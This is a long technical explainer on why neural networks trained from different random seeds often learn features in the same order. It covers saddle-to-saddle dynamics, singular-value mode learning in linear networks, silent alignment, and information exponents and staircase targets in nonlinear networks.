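# Why neural networks can learn in the same order from different random seeds: the theories and their limits

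## Stages, seeds and what it means for an order to repeat

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the function fits a set of examples. Many networks improve unevenly during training, acquiring one identifiable part of their final function after another, and researchers can often tell when each part was acquired. For example, a language model typically learns to copy text long before it learns arithmetic. A stage is a period in which the network acquires one of these parts.

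Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same program begin and end with different weights, yet they often go through the same stages in the same order. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, reported that networks learned the individual examples of common image benchmarks in a similar order from run to run. The agreement carried over, more weakly, to networks with a different architecture (the layout of layers and connections). They also built synthetic datasets on which this agreement disappeared. Training alone therefore doesn't guarantee a repeated order, and an explanation has to include the conditions under which to expect one.

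### Gradient descent on a two-weight network

The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A constant called the learning rate, written η, scales the size of these adjustments.

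Two weights are enough to see the behaviour that matters here. Take a network that multiplies its input x by a weight u, holds the result in a single hidden unit, and multiplies that by a weight v to get the output: f(x) = v·u·x. Suppose the right output is simply x, so that any pair of weights with uv = 1 is a solution, and scale the inputs so that x² averages 1. The loss is then ½(1 − uv)², and one step of gradient descent changes the weights like this:

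u → u + η · v · (1 − uv)

v → v + η · u · (1 − uv)

The bracket is the remaining error, and each line multiplies it by the *other* weight. If v is zero, changing u does nothing to the output, so the gradient for u is zero too.

If both weights start at zero, neither moves, although the loss is 0.5 and could be 0. The origin is not a minimum, because the loss falls when both weights increase by the same small amount. It rises when one weight increases and the other decreases. A point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction is called a saddle. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates a saddle with the surface x² − y², which curves up along one axis and down along the other. Near the origin, the two-weight loss has the same shape, turned by 45 degrees.

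Training often starts close to zero, though never exactly at it. Let u = v = 0.01 and η = 0.1. The error is close to 1 at first, so each step multiplies both weights by about 1.1. Because the weights are so small, this growth initially has little effect on the loss. After 24 steps the weights have grown tenfold, but the loss has only fallen from 0.50 to 0.49. Between steps 30 and 55 it drops from 0.47 to below 0.02. The long flat stretch is called a plateau, and the time the weights take to leave the saddle's neighbourhood is called the escape time.

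During training, larger networks can pass several saddles in a row, with a plateau in the loss at each and a sharp drop between them. This pattern is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose layers only multiply and add. They proved that training from very small weights leads from the saddle at zero to a second saddle, though for networks deeper than three layers the proof guarantees this only with a probability of at least one half. They conjectured the rest of the sequence and supported it with simulations.

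Most of the theory replaces the steps with a smooth curve called gradient flow. RBC Borealis' *gradient flow* derives it by subtracting the old weight from both sides of the update rule, dividing by the learning rate, and letting the learning rate shrink to zero. The left side becomes a derivative, and for the network above the result is du/dt = v(1 − uv), with the matching equation for v. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* finds that the quality of the approximation depends on how sharply the loss curves around the flow's path, and that on simple deep networks gradient descent with ordinary step sizes stays close to it. Gradient flow on the full training loss uses all the examples at once, so two seeds can differ only in their initial weights. In practice a seed also sets the order of the examples, which a theorem about gradient flow does not cover.

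### Small and large initialization

The initialization scale, written ε, is the typical size of the weights at the start. Starting the two-weight network from 0.001 instead of 0.01 lengthens the plateau by about 24 steps and changes little else. Starting it from u = 1.5 and v = 0.1 removes the plateau. The first step cuts the loss by 40 percent because v's gradient now includes a factor of 1.5.

Deeper networks take longer to escape a saddle when their weights start small. With three weights in a row, each weight's gradient contains the product of the other two, which is 0.0001 if the weights are 0.01. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) derived how escape time depends on the initial weight scale ε in networks with smooth activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each hidden unit). The time grows like log(1/ε) if two layers start small,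 and like 1/ε^(r−2) if r layers do, with r at least 3. Making the initial weights ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed delay with two small layers but multiplies the delay by ten with three.

In wide networks, the scale of the initial weights determines what kind of point training starts near. Jacot and colleagues let the variance of these weights shrink with the width w as w^(−γ). For γ above 1, training starts very close to a saddle and far from any best solution. For γ below 1, it starts far from a saddle and close to a best solution, the weights move straight to that solution, and the plateaus fade as the network widens. This second regime is called the lazy or kernel regime. Staged learning belongs mostly to the small-weight regime, but the boundary is gradual. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025)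 raised the scale gradually and found that the plateaus shortened gradually too. At intermediate scales the networks still passed through roughly the same progression from simple solutions to complex ones, so a network can learn in this order even when its loss curve looks smooth.

### What a seed fixes

A seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, so it determines every random choice in a run. Here, those choices are the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Changing the seed does not change the data distribution, the architecture, or settings such as the learning rate.

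*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest large collection of such runs. It adds nine training runs to Pythia, a family of openly released language models, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to fifty. The new runs use different seeds but the same data, code and settings. The seed changes the training sequences themselves as well as their order, because the software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences.

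In other studies, the seed does not always control both the initial weights and the data order. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), it controls both in one set of image experiments and only the initial weights in the others, which the paper describes as common practice. Agreement across seeds can therefore be a weaker finding than it sounds. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separates the two factors by using Pythia variants that differ only in initial weights or only in data order. It tracks which kinds of text contribute most and least to training over time. The broad transitions came at similar points when only the weights changed, and data order seemed to add somewhat more variation.

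### Order, timing and location

"The two runs learned the same way" can mean that the features appeared in the same order, that they appeared at the same training steps, or that the same neurons carry them. In the invented example below, each entry gives the training step at which a feature appears and the hidden neuron that carries it.

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | step 400, neuron 7 | step 1,100, neuron 2 | step 2,600, neuron 5 |
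| Run 2 | step 900, neuron 3 | step 1,500, neuron 8 | step 6,000, neuron 1 |
| Run 3 | step 250, neuron 5 | step 2,900, neuron 7 | step 3,300, neuron 2 |

Every run learns the features in the order A, B, C, but the timing varies. At step 2,700, run 1 has learned all three features, run 2 has learned two and run 3 has learned one. The features' locations also vary between runs. Neuron 7 carries A in run 1 and B in run 3, which is unsurprising because hidden neurons are interchangeable before training.

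In real networks, too, some aspects of learning repeat across seeds while others vary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared Pythia models trained from different seeds, looking for attention heads (the components that let a language model draw on earlier text) that attend to the immediately preceding token. These heads consistently appeared at around step 1,000, but their location varied; in the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports a case where the order repeated even though the timing varied. Across three seeds at each of six model sizes, the step at which a model acquired a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps, but models always learned the easy tasks early and the hard ones late.

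Sometimes even the order differs between seeds. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models, to reproduce a hidden matrix of zeros and ones. It learned the matrix row by row, in abrupt jumps, and the order of the rows changed with the seed. Every row had the same number of ones, so little in the task favored learning any particular row first.

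To measure agreement in order alone, researchers throw away the times and keep the ranks. Spearman's rank correlation between two runs is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's ranks in the two runs. In the table all the ranks are 1, 2, 3, every d is zero, and ρ = 1 for each pair of runs, however far apart the step counts. A fourth run that learned C before B would have ranks 1, 3, 2, giving Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.5 against the others. Complete reversal gives −1.

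Two random orders of three features match exactly one time in six, so a serious test needs a longer list. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 91 small tasks and found a mean ρ of 0.81 over 45 pairs of language models, with the lowest pair at 0.64. These were different models, many trained on different data, so the result is only indirect evidence about seeds. The agreement held when a task counted as learned at a fixed accuracy, but it dropped substantially when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score.

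Even when ρ is high, the order can still change a good deal locally. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) compares the positions of the same examples in two runs with different data mixtures, using relative order because a new mixture changes the overall pace. The positions correlated at 0.87, but examples learned late changed position more than those learned early. ρ also ignores the time between features, so two features that trade places count the same whether they were learned ten training steps apart or ten thousand.

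Comparing the order in which runs learn features also assumes that every run learns the same features. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, some small Pythia models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while other seeds of the same size did. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps the development of a small language model under four seeds and finds strikingly similar large-scale development, except that one structure passes through different stages. A group of tokens breaks away from the main body in only two of the four seeds, so a rank correlation cannot compare the timing of that event across all four.

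### Splitting a task into modes

If the order repeats across seeds, something the runs share must be setting it, and the simplest candidate is the data. Suppose a task has two inputs and two outputs. For each input-output pair, we can average the product of the two values over all examples, then arrange the four averages in a matrix with one row per output. If the rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2), every input correlates with every output, so the task doesn't obviously have separate parts.

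The singular value decomposition finds them by writing any matrix as a sum of modes. Each mode has an input direction, an output direction and a singular value, which gives its strength. For this matrix, one mode has strength 3 and links "both inputs up" to "both outputs up". The other has strength 1 and links "first input up, second down" to "first output up, second down". You can check this by multiplication, since the matrix turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Swapping the two outputs would reverse the second mode's output direction but leave the strengths at 3 and 1.

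None of these numbers depends on the seed. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed that, from suitable initial weights, a linear network with one hidden layer splits into independent copies of the two-weight network, one per mode, with the mode's singular value replacing the 1 in the error term. At a learning rate of 0.1, the strong mode's weights grow by about 30 percent a step and the weak mode's by about 10 percent, so after ten steps the strong mode's weights have grown roughly fourteenfold and the weak mode's 2.6-fold.

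### Six explanations

Saxe and colleagues argue that networks learn correlations in order of strength, starting with the largest singular value. A second explanation is that the simple parts of the target function must be learned before the complicated ones give a usable gradient; *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) describes this as a "staircase" of directions learned one after another. Zhang and colleagues trace the stages to a symmetry of the architecture. Because hidden units are interchangeable, the solutions of small networks reappear as saddles of larger ones, and training can pass them in order of size. Averaging may also explain the shared order, since in a high-dimensional network the random differences between seeds largely cancel and every run follows nearly the same curve. Singular learning theory holds that learning favours degenerate solutions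 early, meaning solutions where the weights can change in many directions without changing the function. The last explanation is chance, since the seed decides which of two features comes first when the data and the architecture barely separate them.

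## The data's strongest correlations are learned first: linear networks

If the data determines the order of learning, the effect should appear even in a network without nonlinearities. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no activation function between them, so with L layers its output is W_L···W₂W₁x. The product of the matrices is another matrix, so adding layers doesn't let the network represent any new functions. It does change how the network learns, because each weight's gradient depends on the weights in the other layers, as in the two-weight network.

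Saxe and colleagues derived the strongest-first rule from an exact solution that applies to one special kind of initial weights. Most later work is about how much of the rule still holds when the initial weights are random, the inputs are correlated, or the architecture changes.

### The learning curve of one mode

Consider two layers trained on squared error, with W₁ leading into the hidden units and W₂ leading out of them. Gradient flow is then

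dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁K)

dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁K)W₁ᵀ

Here C is the input-output correlation matrix, and K is the input correlation matrix, whose entries are the average products of pairs of inputs. The bracketed term is the part of C that the network does not yet reproduce.

These equations can be solved by hand under three assumptions. First, the inputs are whitened, or preprocessed to be uncorrelated, each with a mean square of 1, so K is the identity matrix and drops out. Second, the weights are aligned, which means that each mode has its own direction among the hidden units, perpendicular to those of the other modes, and both layers use it. Third, the weights are balanced, so a mode's weight a in the first layer equals its weight b in the second.

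Aligned modes never interact, so each one follows the two-weight equations with its singular value s in place of 1: da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab). The product w = ab measures how much of the mode the network has learned, from nearly 0 at the start to s at the end. By the product rule, dw/dt = (a² + b²)(s − w). Balance makes a² and b² both equal to w, which leaves

dw/dt = 2(s − w)w.

While w is tiny, the bracket is close to s and w grows like e^(2st). As w approaches s, the bracket shrinks and growth stops. The full solution is an S-shaped logistic curve,

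w(t) = s / (1 + (s/w(0) − 1)·e^(−2st)),

which reaches the halfway mark w = s/2 at

t½ = (1/2s)·ln(s/w(0) − 1).

Apart from the slowly varying logarithm, the learning time is inversely proportional to the singular value. The table below shows this for three modes that all start from w(0) = 10⁻⁶. The loss begins at ½(16 + 4 + 1) = 10.5.

| Singular value s | Half-learning time | Time from 10% to 90% learned | Loss once the network has learned the mode |
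|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.6 to 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.1 to 4.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 5.8 to 8.0 | 0 |

The intervals in the third column don't overlap, so the loss falls in three separate drops.

The seed affects these times only through the logarithm of w(0). The mode with s = 4 would fall behind the mode with s = 2 only if it started below 10⁻¹², a million times lower than the other, which would require weights a thousand times smaller. A mode's starting size combines contributions from all the hidden units, so even in a fairly narrow layer a random draw almost never produces such a gap. When two singular values are closer together, a smaller gap is enough to reverse their order.

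Other orders are possible on this loss surface. The gradient is zero whenever each mode's w is either 0 or its own s, which gives eight combinations for three modes. Seven are saddles, and the eighth is the solution. Training from small weights passes near only three of these saddles (no modes learned, the strongest learned, and the strongest two learned), because the strong modes finish before the weak ones have grown. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) states that every point of zero gradient in such a network is a global minimum or a saddle, so no seed can end in a local minimum that is worse than the solution. Saxe and colleagues also considered hidden layers too narrow for all the modes. With two hidden units and three modes, the only stable outcome is to learn the two strongest.

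### Small weights line up before they grow

An aligned start is artificial because building one requires computing the singular value decomposition first, which amounts to solving the task before training. Balanced weights are artificial too. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) traces the exact solution for balanced weights to work by Fukumizu in 1998 and notes that random Gaussian weights don't meet the balance condition. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) looked for balanced, aligned layers at the start of training in larger networks and did not find them.

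Without alignment, the equations contain extra terms. Two modes that use overlapping sets of hidden units compete, which pushes them towards perpendicular directions. Saxe and colleagues could not solve this general case, but their formula for the aligned case closely approximated simulations that started from small random weights, because small weights align with the data before they are large enough to affect the output.

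Write u_i for the weights into hidden unit i and v_i for the weights out of it. While all the weights are small, the product W₂W₁ is negligible next to C, and the equations reduce to

dv_i/dt = C·u_i and du_i/dt = Cᵀ·v_i.

Each unit now evolves on its own, and in every unit the component along a mode with singular value s grows like e^(st). Suppose all components start at about ε. The strongest reaches order one at time t = ln(1/ε)/s₁, and by then the runner-up has grown to

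ε · e^(s₂t) = ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the remaining components are of this order with probability one. With ε = 0.001 and singular values of 4 and 2, the second component is about 0.03 when the first reaches 1. With ε = 10⁻⁶, it is 0.001. Smaller initial weights therefore separate the stages more cleanly, and how much more depends on the ratio of the singular values.

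By this point, every hidden unit's weights point along the same pair of directions, so the whole layer behaves like one large unit. The seed determines how much of the mode each unit carries, and with which sign, but the units' contributions add up to the same function whatever the seed. Extra hidden units should therefore make little difference to the course of training, and in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, widening a linear network barely changed its loss curve. The weights also become nearly balanced as they grow, because gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, and a mismatch that is large relative to weights of 0.001 is negligible once the weights have reached 1.

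Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, worked out exactly how much earlier alignment happens than growth when the inputs are whitened. In their set-up, the output weights start at zero, and the input weights start as a random set of perpendicular directions multiplied by a small number, √(2ρ). As ρ shrinks to zero, the error in the network's k strongest directions falls at least as fast as e^(−2(s_k − s_(k+1))t), whatever the value of ρ, while the singular values of the network's function stay near zero until a time proportional to ln(1/ρ). Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the plateau without delaying alignment.

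For modes of strength 4 and 2, the alignment factor is e^(−4t), which is about 0.02 at t = 1. At that time the strong mode in the table has reached only 0.003, and its final value is 4. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, who described the effect in 2022, called it silent alignment because the loss has hardly changed by then. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) also reports it in nonlinear networks, on more realistic tasks whose inputs vary more in some directions than in others. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a network is learning nothing, and two runs on the same plateau may already have aligned with the same feature, the one they will learn next.

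Martin and colleagues also analyzed training through to its end. In the limit of small ρ, the network learns the mode with singular value s_i at time ln(1/ρ)/(2s_i), which agrees with the half-learning time for small w(0). Between these times, the network computes exactly the modes it has learned so far. They proved that, from this kind of start, the network learns all the modes in order from strongest to weakest with probability one over the random directions.

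### Many modes at once

Large datasets can have hundreds of modes, many of them close in strength. Martin and colleagues model this case by letting the numbers of inputs, hidden units, outputs and modes grow together until the singular values fill a continuous range. In this limit, the separate drops in the loss merge into a smooth decline, but the network still learns the modes in order of strength. At time t = τ·ln(1/ρ), it has learned the modes with singular values above 1/(2τ) and none of those below. This threshold falls as training continues. In their simulations, the loss falls in steps, which are smaller and much more numerous with 96 inputs than with 24.

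However, the order becomes coarser. Where the range of singular values has a gap, the network's directions above the gap separate from those below it exponentially fast, as they do with a few modes. Without a gap, the proof guarantees only that the error shrinks like 1/t, so neighbouring directions can stay mixed for much longer. Two seeds would probably agree on which tenth of the modes is learned first, but less reliably on the order of two neighbouring modes.

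The network can learn at most one mode per hidden unit. If the data have more modes than that, the threshold stops falling before it reaches the weakest ones, and the network never learns them.

### One rank per saddle

The rank of a matrix is the number of its modes with a nonzero singular value, so a network that learns one mode per stage raises the rank of its function by one at each stage. Jacot and colleagues describe this as a greedy low-rank algorithm. It fits a network with one hidden unit per layer until the loss stops falling, adds one unit to each layer, and fits again, stopping when an extra unit no longer helps. It is greedy because each step starts from the solution of the previous one.

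Their theorem about the first escape applies to random Gaussian weights whose scale shrinks to zero, and it requires the gradient at the origin to have a single largest singular value. Under these conditions, the path out of the first saddle approaches the path that a network with one hidden unit per layer would take, which is the same for every seed. The seed affects the escape time and the rotation of the hidden layers, which determines how the hidden units share the mode. Rotating a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged as long as the next layer undoes the rotation, so two runs that escape in this way pass through the same functions on the way to the second saddle.

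If Jacot and colleagues' conjecture about the later saddles is right, the same holds for the rest of training, because the greedy algorithm has no randomness in its limit. In one experiment, they trained a four-layer network with 100 units in each hidden layer to reconstruct a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3. The loss showed three plateaus, corresponding to saddles of rank 0, 1 and 2. In another experiment, they trained four-layer networks of widths 10, 100 and 1,000 from ten seeds each, and the loss curves of different seeds were more alike in wider networks.

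Learning one rank at a time also affects which solution training reaches. Jacot and colleagues trained networks on 20 percent of the entries of a 30-by-30 matrix of rank 1, then tested them on the whole matrix. When the initial weights were small, the test error approached zero. In the lazy regime, where the network doesn't build up its rank step by step, the networks did no better than guessing zero for every entry.

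A proof for the later saddles faces two obstacles. At the origin, the weights are drawn at random, so with high enough probability training does not start in one of the rare directions that don't lead out of the saddle. At the second saddle there is no new random draw. Earlier training has already determined the path the weights take to it, and the proof would have to show that this path avoids the bad directions. Adding a little noise near each saddle could solve this problem, but it would change the training algorithm. The second obstacle arises in networks with more than two layers, where the loss has a different shape around the second saddle than around the origin. It curves upwards in some directions and is very flat in the ones that lead out, so the analysis of the origin doesn't carry over directly.

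Other proofs cover some of the missing cases. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) describes a 2023 proof that follows gradient descent through every rank until it reaches the rank of the target. Martin and colleagues' theorem covers two-layer networks with whitened inputs and the particular initialization they use. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training as an open problem for neural networks in general, especially deeper ones.

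### When the inputs are correlated

Without whitening, the matrix K returns to the equations. The easiest case is one where the inputs are uncorrelated but differ in variance. Suppose the target multiplies an input of variance c by a coefficient β. The correlation between that input and its output is s = βc, and the equation for the mode becomes

dw/dt = 2(s − cw)w.

The early growth rate is still 2s, so if two inputs have the same coefficient, the network learns the one with more variance first. The order therefore also depends on the units of measurement. Multiplying an input by ten doesn't change the information in it, but can make the network learn it first.

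When the inputs are correlated with one another, C and K generally have different directions, and the closed-form solution no longer applies. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) conjectured a rule for this case in *Alternating Gradient Flows*. Under this rule, in the limit of vanishing initial weights, the network again learns one rank at a time. After k stages, its function is the ordinary least-squares solution restricted to k output directions, the top k eigenvectors of the matrix CK⁻¹Cᵀ. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Learning a direction lowers the loss by half its eigenvalue. The waiting times follow instead from the singular values of the part of C that the network hasn't yet accounted for.

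Kunin and colleagues tested the rule on two-layer linear networks with a random linear target and Gaussian inputs whose variances followed a power law. The rule predicted the training curves well whether or not the directions of C and K matched. When they match, it reduces to a sequence that Gidel and colleagues proposed earlier.

The rule assumes that training finds the best available solution at each rank, but it may not. For example, suppose that two uncorrelated inputs each drive their own output, the first with variance 4 and coefficient 1, and the second with variance 1 and coefficient 3. Their correlations are 4 and 3, so the first grows faster from small weights, and learning it lowers the loss by 2. The best rank-one solution uses the second, which would lower the loss by 4.5. Ranking features by how fast they grow is only sure to match ranking them by how much they reduce the error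 when the inputs are whitened, because the reduction is then s²/2.

Neither ranking involves the seed. But Martin and colleagues caution that for general input correlations, the order may depend on the path training takes. A single list of numbers from the data would then no longer determine the order in advance.

### Features that switch off again

Correlated inputs can also make a network drop a feature it has already learned. The clearest example comes from diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own two weights: f(x) = Σ u_i·v_i·x_i. Such a network is a row of two-weight networks that share one output and therefore one error. Each product u_i·v_i is the coefficient of one input, or one coordinate of the solution. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) proves which saddles gradient flow visits and when it jumps between them, from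 the first plateau to the last. The result holds for almost any regression data in the limit of vanishing initial weights.

While a coordinate is small, it grows at a rate set by the correlation between its input and the remaining error, which is the negative of the loss gradient for that coordinate. Its size therefore depends on the accumulated rate since the start of training. Their rule uses a running total of this rate for each coordinate, starting at zero, with time measured in units of ln(1/α), where α is the initialization scale. A coordinate stays off while its total is between −1 and 1. It can switch on with a positive coefficient when the total reaches 1, or with a negative coefficient when it reaches −1. The network then jumps to the point with the lowest loss among those that the totals allow. This changes every rate, and the totals continue from their current values.

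Because the totals carry over, a coordinate that has ranked second for several stages can switch on before one whose rate has only just become larger. Pesme and Flammarion point out that this contradicts a common account, in which training leaves each saddle along the direction where the loss curves down most steeply. That account describes a different algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, which can end at a different solution. The modes in the table also carry over their progress. The mode with s = 2 reaches its halfway mark at 3.6 because it has been growing from the beginning, even while the strong mode dominated the loss.

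Pesme and Flammarion illustrate the rule with two inputs whose true coefficients are −0.2 and 2. The inputs are correlated with each other, and the second has such a large effect that the first also correlates positively with the output, despite its negative coefficient. Training then goes as follows:

1. The first coordinate's total reaches 1, and the network jumps from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0). The coefficient has the wrong sign.
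2. The second coordinate's total reaches 1. With the second input in use, the first should be negative, but its total is still at 1 and cannot skip to −1. The network jumps to (0, 1.6), and the first coordinate switches off.
3. The first coordinate's total drifts down from 1 to −1. The coordinate switches on again, now with the right sign, and training ends at (−0.2, 2).

The data determine this whole sequence. Starting the weights at α times any fixed set of positive numbers leaves the limit unchanged, and the rule needs adjusting only if some coordinates start at a different power of α from others. But the example complicates measuring the order in which features appear, because the first input is the first to appear and the last to reach its correct coefficient.

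No coefficient switches off in easier data, where only r of the true coefficients are nonzero, their sizes are well separated, and the inputs are nearly uncorrelated with similar variances. Pesme and Flammarion showed that training then takes exactly r stages, with the coefficient β_i switching on at a time of about 1/|β_i|, so the largest comes first. Kunin and colleagues proved that, in this architecture, their own approximation to gradient flow gives the same saddles and jump times as Pesme and Flammarion's rule.

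### A comparison with a nonlinear network

Saxe and colleagues compared their learning curves with those of a nonlinear network on one task. The data were 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated by a random process on a binary tree with five levels. Features flipped with a probability of 0.1 as they passed down the branches, so items on nearby branches shared most of their features. In such data, the broad divisions between the main branches have the largest singular values. The theory therefore predicts that a network learns to tell the main branches apart before it learns finer distinctions within them. Saxe and colleagues liken this to the way infants' concepts become more finely divided as they develop.

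They trained a linear network with 32 hidden units from small random weights, and a second network with the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve that is almost straight near zero. They plotted seven modes, from the strongest to the 31st. Because a nonlinear network's modes aren't directly visible in its weights, they computed the correlations between the inputs and the tanh network's outputs at each point in training, and used these to measure the strength of each of the data's modes. The logistic formula approximated both networks reasonably well. They also repeated the simulations from 100 random starts and compared the half-learning times with the formula. The networks learned the modes later than the formula predicted, which they attributed to competition between modes and to the flattening of the tanh curve.

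The two resemble each other early in training because tanh(z) is nearly z when z is small, so a tanh network with small weights starts out nearly linear and aligns with the strongest mode in the same way. Once the weights have grown, the linear prediction is no longer guaranteed to hold, and Saxe and colleagues warned that the agreement was "likely to be problem dependent". Their task also suited the linear theory, because all the distinctions it tested appeared in C. Many targets do not appear in C at all. For example, if the right output is the product of two independent inputs that each average zero, it has no correlation with either of them. Every entry of C is then zero, and the linear theory gives no time at which a network would learn the target.

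## Simple parts of the target are learned before complex ones

Nonlinear networks can learn the product of two independent inputs, but this usually takes longer than learning a target that correlates with a single input. This difference suggests a second explanation for why networks with different seeds learn in the same order. All the runs train on the same target function, so if its simple terms take much less training than its complex ones, every run should learn the simple terms first.

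Most of this theory concerns inputs with a large number d of independent coordinates, and targets that depend on only a few directions in the input space. In the simplest case, the coordinates are standard Gaussian and the target is a function of one number, θ·x, where x is the input and θ is an unknown unit vector. The network has to find θ before it can fit any part of the target.

### Degree and the information exponent

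Theorists write such a target as a sum of Hermite polynomials to rank its parts by complexity. The first four are He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z and He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3. If z is standard Gaussian, the average product of any two different Hermite polynomials is zero, so each term describes a part of the target that the others don't.

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) showed that the time needed to find θ depends largely on the lowest degree above zero with a nonzero coefficient in this sum. The paper calls this degree the information exponent, written k here. Common activation functions such as the sigmoid have k = 1, while z² and |z| have k = 2. A polynomial's information exponent can be lower than its degree. For example, z³ equals He₃(z) + 3He₁(z), so its exponent is 1, but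 subtracting 3z leaves only He₃(z) and raises the exponent to 3.

### The search from a random start

Take a single hidden unit with the same activation function as the target and a weight vector w of length 1. Its overlap with θ is m = w·θ. A random vector of length 1 spreads that length over all d coordinates, so its overlap with any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000.

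The average product of He_j(w·x) and He_j(θ·x) is proportional to m^j. The loss is therefore a constant minus a sum of powers of m, and the lowest power, m^k, dominates while m is small. The derivative of m^k, which pulls w towards θ, is proportional to m^(k−1), or d^(−(k−1)/2) at the start of training. In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, the pull is 1 for k = 1, 0.01 for k = 2 and 0.0001 for k = 3.

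Ben Arous and colleagues studied training on one new example per step, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. With a step size of δ/d, m grows by about (δ/d)·m^(k−1) per step. When k is 3 or more, m stays near its starting value most of the time and takes about d^(k/2)/δ steps to escape.

A larger δ would shorten this, but gradients from single examples are noisy. Over T steps the noise adds up to about δ√T/d, which must stay below the initial overlap of 1/√d to avoid overwhelming the signal. This limits δ to about √(d/T), and substituting that value gives T ≈ d^(k−1).

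The number of examples needed is therefore about d for k = 1, d log d for k = 2, and d^(k−1) for larger k. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that these numbers are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that substantially fewer are not. Once the overlap is no longer tiny, training needs only about d more examples, whatever k is. For k of 2 or more, nearly all the data is therefore used while the overlap is still tiny, and the loss hardly falls during that time.

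For the target x₁ + He₃(x₂), a network with d inputs should find the first direction after about d examples and the second after about d². With 1,000 inputs, the second therefore takes roughly 1,000 times as many examples as the first. The seed has a much smaller effect on these times. For k = 3, ignoring noise, a unit that starts with half the usual overlap needs about twice as long. In simulations with 3,000 inputs, four runs from random starts followed visibly different curves during the search, while four runs that started from an overlap of 0.5 stayed close together.

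A single unit can also start with an overlap of the wrong sign. If k is odd and at least 3, the gradient then pushes the overlap back towards zero. A network with many units mostly avoids this problem because some units start with the right sign.

Wide networks also learn low-degree terms first when the target depends on many input directions. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, the network first learns the target's linear and quadratic parts, and higher-degree terms later drive its units to specialize.

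### Prerequisites and leaps

So far, each term has had its own direction and its own search time. But learning one term can also make another easier. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, analyzed this effect for targets built from products of inputs. Let every input be +1 or −1, and compare two targets:

- x₁x₂x₃
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The second contains the first and two more terms, yet a network learns it much faster.

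To see why, let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be a unit's weights on the three inputs. While they are small, the unit's correlation with x₁x₂x₃ is proportional to w₁w₂w₃, so the gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the other two. At the start every weight is about 1/√d, so each gradient is about 1/d. On the first target, all three weights have to grow together from these small values, which takes about d² steps.

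On the second target, the term x₁ gives w₁ a gradient of order one from the first step, so the network learns this term in about d steps. The gradient that x₁x₂ gives w₂ is proportional to w₁, which is no longer tiny, so w₂ grows too. Then w₁w₂ is of order one, and the last term is as easy to learn as the first was. The total number of steps needed to learn the target is of order d. Functions of this kind are called staircases.

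Leap complexity measures the highest step in such a staircase. It is the largest number of new variables that any one term introduces when the target's terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and 3 for x₁x₂x₃ alone. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the terms introduce one, two and four new variables, so the leap is 4. With Gaussian inputs, a new variable counts as many times as the degree of its Hermite polynomial. Variables that appeared in earlier terms add nothing, whatever their degree.

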